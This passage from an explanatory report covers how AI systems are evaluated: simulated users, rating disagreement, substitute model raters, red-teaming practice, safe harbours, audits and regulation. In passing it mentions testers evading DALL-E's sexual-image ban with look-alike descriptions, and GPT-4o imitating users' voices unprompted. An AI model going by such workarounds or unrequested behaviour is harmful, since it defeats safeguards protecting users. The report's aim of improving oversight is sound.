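If real customers complained in 30% of their messages and simulated ones in 10%, for example, the similarity score would be 50. The researchers averaged four such behavioural scores with two others, one for how often the tasks succeeded and one for how users rated the service. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

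The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the system made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the systems under test succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below many of the general models.

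Simulated users also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests only with simulated users may overlook failures that affect these groups.

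The evidence is more favourable in *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of a user's background and writing style reached a correlation of 0.7 with human judgements, on a scale where 1 means that both put everything in the same order. That is high enough to help choose between early versions of a product. The simulators' ratings could still be too high or too low overall, since a simulator that added two points to every human rating would have a correlation of 1.

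Replacing participants with simulated patients can also save less money than expected. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. The platform, the doctors and the researchers' time cost extra, but a trial with simulated patients also needs doctors to write the scenarios. A developer could reasonably use simulations to find and fix obvious faults, then pay for a trial with people before release.

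### Rare harms and people outside the trial

Even a large trial will probably miss a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot gives fatal advice in one conversation out of 10,000. The three chatbot groups produced 1,800 responses in total, so the chance of seeing at least one such case would be about 16% (1 − 0.9999^1800). At the same rate, a million users with one conversation each would produce about 100 cases. Records from a service as busy as *Symptomate* would probably contain about a dozen such cases, but someone would have to find out what happened to the patients.

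The medical trial also used common conditions and invented patients. This protected participants, but Bean and colleagues point out that results might differ for rarer illnesses, and that nobody in the trial felt the stress of being seriously ill.

A trial that measures only its participants cannot show how a system affects people who never use it. If chatbots sent many healthy people to hospital, other patients would wait longer, including those who had never used a chatbot. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbot users overestimated the urgency of their symptoms, but they recommend monitoring this as use grows. To measure the effect on waiting times, researchers would have to compare whole hospitals or regions with and without the chatbot. Similarly, a trial that recruits only benefits caseworkers who rely on a chatbot would miss its effects on claimants, unless the researchers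 also tracked what happened to the claims.

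## Combining judgements that disagree

In the medical trial, doctors had decided the right service for each scenario before anyone took part. An evaluator who asks whether an output is harmful usually has no such answer to check against, and has to build one from the raters' judgements. When the raters disagree, the result can depend on the rule for combining their judgements.

### One vote under several rules

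Suppose 100 people judge a chatbot's joke about an ethnic minority, and ten of them belong to that minority. If eight of those ten and 18 of the other 90 call the joke harmful, then 26% of the whole panel considers it harmful, compared with 80% of the minority members.

| Rule | Share calling it harmful | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the whole panel | 26 ÷ 100 = 26% | Not harmful |
| Average of the two groups, counted equally | (80% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 50% | Tie |
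| Each in-group vote counts ten times | (80 + 18) ÷ (100 + 90) = 52% | Harmful |
| Jury of seven in-group members and five others | (7 × 80% + 5 × 20%) ÷ 12 = 55% | Harmful, on average |
| A majority of either group is enough | 80% of the in-group | Harmful |
| Report each group separately | 80% and 20% | None |
| Discussion, then a second vote | Depends on who changes their mind | Open |

A simple majority gives everyone the same say and leaves the organiser little room to steer the result, but the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most rating tasks use only three to five people. If an organiser picks five of these 100 people at random, there is a 58% chance that the panel includes no one from the minority.

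Weighting can reverse the verdict, but only with a large weight. If each in-group vote counts w times, the harmful share is (8w + 18) ÷ (10w + 90), which passes one half once w exceeds 9. An organiser might defend a weight of ten because the minority bears the harm, but that would be much harder if the organiser chose it after seeing the votes. At that weight, the verdict also flips back if one in-group rater changes sides, because the share drops from 52% to 46%. Weighting by expertise uses the same arithmetic and has the same weaknesses.

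Averages cause a different problem when people rate on a scale. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, though one woman gave the comment the highest possible rating.

A second vote after discussion could change the majority's verdict on the joke if 25 of the 74 people who saw no harm changed their votes. That is plausible if the joke relies on a slur that outsiders don't recognise, because somebody can explain it. If everyone understood the joke the first time, insiders may give in because outsiders outnumber them nine to one. In the TASTE study of research proposals, discussion cleared up some misreadings but did not raise agreement overall. An organiser who holds a second vote should therefore publish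 the results of both.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can look impressive when most outputs are harmless, since two people who nearly always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters judge 50 outputs. They both call 5 harmful and 35 harmless, and each calls another 5 harmful that the other calls harmless. They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Each calls 20% of the outputs harmful, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, a convention that Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) follow in *Particip-AI*. If both raters had called half the outputs harmful, the same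 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so a low value partly reflects how rare one of the answers is.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It gives almost the same result here (1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.323 ≈ 0.38), but also works with many raters, missing ratings and scales with more than two points. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.44 for ratings of politeness, 0.27 for toxic comments and 0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations.

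A value like 0.24 may mean that raters were careless. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, and removed 19 of 123 raters. This sort of filter could also remove careful raters, since someone who honestly saw no harm in any conversation would look the same as someone clicking through without reading.

Raters may also disagree because the question is vague. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on clinical evaluation, attributes some disagreement to underspecified prompts and to scoring criteria that specialists in different fields interpret differently. It recommends reporting agreement for each criterion, because a single overall figure would not show which criterion needs rewriting.

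Raters may also disagree because they hold different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored a chatbot's answers about mental health from 1 to 5. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the first expert gave 170 answers a 4, and the third gave 163 of those same answers a 2. Careless raters could hardly produce such a regular pattern. An average of 3 would represent neither view. But the scores alone don't show whether the third expert had stricter values or understood "boundaries" differently. Asking the experts is the quickest way to find out.

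### Datasets that keep the disagreement

DICES, a dataset released in 2023, was an early attempt to preserve disagreement among raters instead of settling it by majority vote. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 123 people in the United States, from several age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single yes made the rating "unsafe". Filtering out careless work left 104 people's ratings, about a third of which were "unsafe". Because the dataset records each person's answers alongside their age group, gender and ethnicity, anyone can test different rules for combining the same ratings. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

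A successor study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), covers AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each defined by a combination of age, gender and ethnicity. The participants rated 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting image, and their agreement was again 0.24. The researchers then simulated the small panels that companies normally use, with five raters each. Of 450 pairs that concerned bias, a panel of only South Asian, only Latino or only Black raters would probably flag 24 to 28 that a panel of everyone else would pass. The share would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which earlier raters were split.

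Disagreement between raters depended partly on how the question was worded. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful each image was to them personally and how harmful others would find it. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater was 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. For harm to others, it was only 53%. An evaluator who asks only what "people" would find harmful may therefore miss some of the differences that a varied panel was meant to reveal.

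Group membership still explains little of the disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight datasets, including both of these. On average, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural region accounted for about as much. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that a model predicted a person's ratings considerably better when given their earlier ratings, but hardly better when given their demographic details. Evaluators should normally expect a much smaller difference between groups than the 80% to 20% split in the invented joke example. A report that breaks results down by group should therefore also show how much people disagree within each group.

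### Choosing a jury

If a system has to give one answer, somebody must choose whose votes count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed making this choice openly. The method trains a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men of various ethnicities. The software repeatedly draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines the predictions into a verdict, without the jurors ever meeting or discussing anything.

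A moderator can also vary the jury by topic, or ask for the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict. In the joke example, a jury of six in-group members and six others would be tied on average, and replacing one of the others with an in-group member would break the tie.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many seats for people who were not White as the original dataset would have implied, and they changed 14% of the classifications. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the method's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. These figures show that the method predicts individual raters better, but not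 that the changed classifications were improvements, which depends on whether the moderators chose the right juries.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, extends the idea to choosing among several possible answers and to values that change over time. New jurors answer a small set of questions, and the system fits a short list of weights for each juror without retraining the rest of the system. The voting rule can also change the result. Suppose seven of 12 jurors want a chatbot to refuse a request and five want it to comply, but the seven split four to three between two nearly identical refusals. If the answer with the most first choices wins, the chatbot complies. Under instant run-off voting, the refusal with three votes is eliminated, its supporters' votes move to the other refusal, and refusal wins by seven to five. Freedman prefers this rule because language models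 often produce near-duplicates. So far, Freedman has tested the system only on simulated people, whose values were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

### Facts for experts, acceptability for those affected

Some disagreements disappear when the evaluator splits the question and asks each group a different part, so that neither has to outvote the other. Experts could decide whether an answer is factually wrong, and affected people could decide whether it is acceptable. For example, a tax specialist knows when a pensioner has to repay the winter fuel payment, but pensioners are better placed to judge whether a confident "no" followed by a caveat is an acceptable way to tell them.

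Counting votes is a poor way to settle the factual part of a disagreement, however. *Preferred, Not Safer* points out that clinicians' scores may diverge because only some of them noticed a hidden hazard. If only one doctor in five spots a dangerous drug interaction, a majority vote discards the warning. An evaluator should show the other doctors the evidence and have them score again. Experts can also agree on the facts but apply different standards, as the three mental health experts may have done. Their professional titles don't settle whose standard should apply.

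Affected people also know facts that experts don't. A linguist from another country may not know that the prisoners' names in the Singapore example belong to particular ethnic groups. When Mun and colleagues asked 295 lay people in the United States to imagine uses of AI and their harms, the participants raised concerns, such as distrust of institutions, that complemented those on experts' lists.

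The experts' field also matters. In DICES, specialists in online safety disagreed with the majority of lay raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the specialists saw a danger in 30% of the conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. In the image study, raters trained in safety policy missed many cases of bias that the more varied panel flagged. Both groups of specialists were applying written policies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people construct what counts as harm when they choose categories and metrics. One widely used red-teaming dataset defines harm by human raters' preferences, and another defines it as a breach of the model's own safety rules. If experts alone write the categories, affected people can judge only the harms that the experts thought of.

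The two judgements also depend on each other. Someone might find a chatbot's reassuring answer about a headache acceptable until a doctor explains that the symptoms suggest a bleed in the brain. It therefore makes sense for experts to report errors and their likely consequences, and for affected people to judge acceptability after reading that report.

### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting ten in-group raters for every output is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to answer as a member of the group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this approach and found that, without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated people. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments as 0.052 more offensive than raters did on average, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the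 same as everyone's, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The profiles seem to have triggered a stereotype that these groups take offence more easily. A model prompted this way might rate the joke as harmful, as most of the minority did, but it might also rate jokes they would enjoy as harmful.

These figures are for models trained to follow instructions. In versions without that training, profiles improved the match for every group. Larger models matched human ratings better overall, but profiles improved the match no more than they did in smaller models.

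Predicting a group's average is easier. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, researchers had models estimate what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average rating of three to five women. Errors grew as groups became smaller or more specific. Letting a model reason at length sometimes made its estimates worse, because it began applying its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's opinion.

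Adding more models helps little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) had 32 models judge how pairs or sets of sentences relate logically. Together, the models matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four human labels would. The paper projects that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four human labels, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The exact numbers may not carry over from logic to judgements of harm. Both studies suggest that models could stand in for the usual handful of raters on a broad question, but neither supports replacing a panel of 100.

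Models might instead help decide which outputs people should see. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small models to pick out comments that only one cultural group considered unsafe. The better one scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. Stronger models may do better. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses human ratings to correct the models' output and collects more ratings where the models do worst. This gives more of the work to groups that models represent badly, so the researchers stress fair pay. Even a perfect prediction would not give the group a say in the decision, so *From Fallback to Frontline* accepts that some decisions need the people themselves.

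### One standard or several verdicts

A developer must release a model or hold it back, and a moderator must remove a comment or leave it up. A common standard makes such decisions possible and lets outsiders compare systems. It also prevents an organisation from collecting several verdicts and quoting the most convenient one.

The main argument for plural verdicts is that a single verdict can hide a serious objection. Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often this happens by sorting countries into four groups according to their values. For each comment or image, they calculated the probability that a majority in each group would call it unsafe. If eight out of ten votes in a group are for "unsafe", that probability is 97%. Between 11% and 14% of the items in four datasets were probably unsafe to exactly one group, so a panel without that group would have passed them. But this method can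 count an item when only two out of three votes in one group are for "unsafe", if the other groups clearly disagree. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

The researchers count such items as missed dangers, which assumes that the group that objected is right. One of their examples is a comment asking how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from a group of countries with more traditional values found it harmful, but none of the eight from countries with secular values did. A platform that removed everything to which any group objected would soon remove a lot of criticism of powerful institutions. The objection to the joke seems weightier because its targets are people, not an institution, but the evaluator cannot rely on any voting rule to make that distinction.

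Evaluators can combine the two approaches by fixing a decision rule before anyone votes, applying it, and publishing each group's results beside the verdict. A reader would then see that the joke passed with 26% against it, and that eight of the ten people it was about had objected. With only ten people in a group, the evaluator should leave out their ages and other details, or colleagues and neighbours may be able to work out who voted which way.

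## When the evaluated party is a developer

A developer that invites outsiders to test its product can usually decide whether anyone else learns what the testers found. The company owns the system, writes the contract and sets the release date, so it makes most of the choices about the testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has made these choices since 2022. It is the company's own account, but it is fairly frank about the method's limits.

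### From invitation to publication

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know which new abilities to expect. They prioritized science, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking for GPT-4, and misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. They then look for testers who suit those areas. Testers can add areas once they start, but a company that hasn't thought about welfare benefits is unlikely to have invited a benefits adviser who could point out the gap.

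Personal connections may also affect who gets to take part. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps applicants get into its programmes. The impression comes from informal conversations, not a count of applications. Prize contests are open to people with neither connections nor training. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one that the security company Gray Swan opened in October 2026 with $300,000 from developers including Anthropic and Meta.

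Gray Swan also runs private rounds for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards, and admits only vetted testers who sign nondisclosure agreements. Companies have good reasons for these agreements, since a tester may see an unreleased product or learn how to get dangerous instructions out of it. But an agreement can also keep a tester from warning anybody. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators typically work under one-off, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Readers of a favourable result therefore usually can't tell whether the tester was free to publish an unfavourable one.

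The company also picks which version of the model people test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but some of its failures may be gone by release. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will get but leaves less time for changes. Testing after release covers the whole product, including account monitoring, but by then the public is using it. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send messages and read the answers but can't look inside the model. A small number of failures means little unless the company also says which version people tested and through which interface.

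OpenAI usually asks testers to report their findings in a set format, with the prompt, the answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. Engineers can easily turn such a report into an automatic test. The format works less well for concerns like one that charity staff raised about GOV.UK Chat, that some people would be too frightened to use it. That concern involves no prompt or answer, so a tester would have nowhere to record it except perhaps in the notes.

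After testing, OpenAI's staff work out which examples an existing policy covers and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, the staff decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. When they do, the company's view prevails because only it can change the model.

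OpenAI publishes some of the results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. A company may describe the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples that influenced its decisions, but it chooses how much to disclose. Readers can learn from the examples that the company fixed some problems, but not how many it left unfixed. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards vary a lot and sometimes don't name the evaluators.

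### What testers say about the work

Red teamers describe a less orderly process in *Organization Matters*, an interview study of 17 people working in China. Eleven said testing started only after the software had been built, and four said it came just before release. By then, redesigning the software in response to a finding can delay the launch and cost a lot of money.

One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another described testing weather-forecasting software and pausing the sensors that fed it. Managers at first liked the testers' invented disaster reports and considered using them in promotion. Later they were furious and ordered the testers to stop, though the defenders could not fix the weakness.

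The testers also had weak links to users, and few used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When the interviewers asked whom they were protecting, one said teenagers, another said people who believe things easily, and a third said only the customers of the company's own shop. One firm recruited users, but it wanted especially aggressive ones who could act as attackers. Such users may be very good at breaking a system, but they poorly represent people who trust it too much.

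Experts didn't always make up for the missing users. Psychologists helped one company design a therapy chatbot, but some people became impatient or anxious when the chatbot sent them questionnaires suited to a clinic, so the company shortened the questionnaires. Another team found in a survey that older people were unlikely to trust the technology again after it gave them false information once. A list of harmful answers would not necessarily reveal either problem.

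The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Some of the practices are particular to China, such as testing against a government-compiled list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, but the reluctance to hear bad news just before a launch probably exists elsewhere too.

### Guidance and practice

Official advice recommends far more participation than companies practise. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including governments, intergovernmental bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended involving people to shift some decision-making power towards them, and 22 expected it to help developers anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work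 on AI and interviewed ten of them.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At most about one in seven of the developers who said their system affects the public involved the public. Developers were much more likely to involve typical users (58%) and domain experts (23%). The most common reasons for involving people were commercial, such as understanding what customers need, while only 11% wanted to give people affected by the system some agency.

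The usual methods were prototype testing and usability testing, which come late in development. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what a system was for. Management or the client normally set the purpose, and outsiders could then comment on smaller things like the interface.

Kallina and colleagues also checked whether developers who expected to affect a group were more likely to involve it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about the public, because 4% of 130 is only about five people. Most respondents came from an online research panel that could not select AI workers directly, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The survey also covered involvement in development as a whole, not just testing. Still, the gap in the table is too wide to be easily explained by these problems.

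An earlier study, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), found much the same obstacles. For it, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts in late 2022 and early 2023. The interviewees described participation as expensive and scattered among enthusiasts, and saw no incentive for companies to be open about it. Some worried about exploiting participants. A general-purpose model also has no obvious community to consult, because people might use it for almost anything. Participants in the projects the interviewees described had no power to make decisions. The researchers sought interviewees interested in participation, so practice at the average company was probably no better.

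### Protection for uninvited testers

People can test a public chatbot without the company's invitation, but doing so may break its terms of service. Companies forbid users to draw out harmful material, which is what red teamers try to do. A company can close a tester's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies had suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal, and that other researchers avoided sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with friends.

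"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The legal part is a promise not to sue. The technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension, which would stop their testing even if they faced no lawsuit. A company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or give suspended users a proper appeal.

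An attacker could pose as a researcher. Letting universities vouch for testers reduces this risk but favours people with university connections. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might have struggled to find a sponsor. An appeal is fairer to such people, although they lose access while they wait for a decision.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for finding software flaws, published a safe-harbour framework. CyberScoop compares it with a US Justice Department policy from four years earlier, under which prosecutors don't charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. Unlike that policy, HackerOne's framework can stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, but only if the company adopts it.

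### A shared way to report flaws

Protected testers still need somewhere to send what they find. OpenAI invites reports of security flaws and pays for some of them, but a misleading answer about benefits is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) sets out a procedure for problems of this kind. A user submits one or more examples of output that the model should not produce, argues that they fall outside the model's stated scope, and says whether the error seems to be one-off or systematic. The company accepts or rejects the report, and the user can appeal a rejection to adjudicators. The company therefore doesn't make the final decision on whether something counts as a flaw, but it still writes the scope. If it has never said that a chatbot should mention important exceptions, a pensioner who got a confident "no" about the winter fuel payment may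 have no grounds for a report.

The same flaw can also affect several companies' models at once. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, points out that coordination is particularly hard in such cases. Sending one report to every affected company would save the tester from repeating the work, but it would also show more people how to misuse the models. An open channel would also bring in many trivial reports that somebody has to read. A sensible system would keep dangerous details private until the companies have had time to respond, with a deadline so that the details aren't withheld indefinitely.

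### Audits and who pays for them

An auditor examines a company more deeply than a red teamer usually can, and looks at its decisions as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, plus limited internal information | Possible, with early pilots done |
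| 2 | At least months | Some of the model's inner workings, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | All models in full, and any area that causes concern | Not yet possible |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect deliberate deception | Not yet possible |

The higher levels matter because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A company may run a well-protected public chatbot alongside an internal model with far fewer limits, or it may change a filter soon after the audit. At the first two levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud.

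Companies can reasonably object that each additional person with access to a model's inner workings could leak them, and that competitors or hostile governments would pay well for what auditors see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Cost is a harder problem, because an audit that lasts for years may be affordable for the largest developers but not for a small one. This is a reason to match the level of auditing to the danger.

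An audit by specialists doesn't by itself give the public a say. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommends that auditors check whether a company adequately sought the views of workers, consumers and communities, and whether it used them. Under such a rule, holding a workshop would not be enough to pass.

Auditors also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they call for other ways of paying for audits. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund from which an independent body hires the auditors. Companies would probably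 object to paying for auditors they hadn't chosen and then sharing secrets with them. The independent body would also need protection from pressure by governments and companies.

Microsoft has tried a simpler way to reduce a funder's influence on results. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which funds 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the gifts as unrestricted and says that the company does not want to steer the research towards its own products. According to Pistorius (2026), the University of Washington received $25,000 for the work of Emily Tseng, who leads a laboratory on the social side of AI safety. If the other gifts are the same size, the programme costs $450,000, a very small sum for Microsoft.

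Researchers who receive an unrestricted gift can publish what they like, but Microsoft chose the laboratories, and those that hope for another gift may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. The alliance also includes a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and kinds of attack who can take part in Microsoft's own red-teaming. They should help with failures that Microsoft's staff would not recognise, but lay people have no stated place in the network.

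### What European and American rules ask

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models alongside their own staff. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked early for evaluators and could not find any.

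The code also covers the period after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing them. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The code therefore gives the evaluators a company accepts much of the safe harbour that researchers had asked for.

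Lay people have a smaller role. The code mentions community consultations, user feedback and conversations with affected groups as methods a company may use, but a company can comply without them. Kallina and colleagues note that the AI Act encourages stakeholders to take part in designing AI systems, though only in general terms.

The choice of risks also matters. Brundage and colleagues' comparison of rules found that the European code only partly covers harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI do not cover them. Users and their families are likely to notice these harms before specialists in biological weapons do.

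In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals for regulating AI before it, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These provisions would give power over developers to government officials rather than to users or members of affected communities.

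### When a government brings in the public

Governments already test company models, mostly with specialists. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to submit models to American and British government institutes before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The institutes look for threats to national security and large-scale dangers to the public. It makes sense to keep amateurs away from tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But the British agreement also includes research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations, and ordinary users would have a lot to contribute to that research.

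When a government body invites the public to take part, as NIST and Singapore's IMDA did in their exercises, the government rather than the developer decides who participates, what they try to do and who grades the results. It can also publish the instructions and scores, as both bodies did. The developer can't leave an embarrassing category out of the report.

Unless a law requires it to take part, the company still chooses whether to enter, as the product owners at CAMLIS did, and what to do about the results. A bad score in NIST's ARIA programme has no automatic consequence, which probably makes companies more willing to volunteer. If a government named the worst performers and demanded repairs, it would learn more about the companies that stayed, but the ones with the most to hide would have a good reason to stay away, and only compulsory testing would prevent that.

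A government isn't always a neutral organiser, since it may want to buy the product or attract the company's investment. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single body controls the oversight of AI. The same reasoning supports letting a university or community organisation run some of the public tests while the government secures access to the models.

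### What makes a developer act on findings

Developers are most likely to act on findings that arrive before release and describe something they already consider a problem. Testers of an early DALL-E system found that they could get round the ban on sexual images by describing things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Other testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI built safeguards and tests for this. Both examples come from OpenAI, which had an incentive to choose successes.

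It also helps if a finding becomes a test that the company can repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took testers' prompts on subjects such as misleading images and self-harm, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and automatically checked whether the system refused or reworded the requests. The company can then use these tests to catch failures in later versions, even after the original testers have left. This works for failures that a program can recognise, but it does much less to address a complaint that the product shouldn't exist in its present form.

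A good argument is often not enough to get a problem fixed when the fix would cost money. One practitioner interviewed by Kallina and colleagues had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared mainly about bad press and its effect on the company's figures. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with commercial interests. Legal duties had more influence. Only 28% of survey respondents gave them as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons.

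A law that punishes only the worst offender has a limited effect. In *Organization Matters*, an engineer at an online shop explained that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant. A fixed threshold makes this strategy harder. The makers of an app for trying on clothes and make-up came under pressure when early tests showed that it fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. Utah's 95% rule for Nolla's acne app is also a fixed threshold.

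Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. A threshold also requires someone to check the repairs. NTIA wanted auditors to examine whether companies had dealt adequately with new risks, and whether someone with enough authority who had not helped build the system had reviewed it. A cheaper check would be to ask the original testers to try again on the repaired version.

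## When the evaluated party is a public agency

In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly noted visits from a male friend. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that she took the office to court and won. Someone who dislikes a company's chatbot can switch to another, but people who depend on a public agency, as Grumböck did, often cannot opt out of its systems. The law may, however, entitle them to information, reasons for a decision and an appeal, and it sometimes obliges the agency to consult them.

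Most of these rights help a person after a decision has gone wrong. There is much less law on who takes part in testing a system beforehand.

### What the rules require

American federal agencies must follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memo M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Systems that decide on federal benefits or look for benefit fraud normally count as high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place. They must test such a system before using it, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and, "when appropriate", give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Someone from the same agency who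 did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

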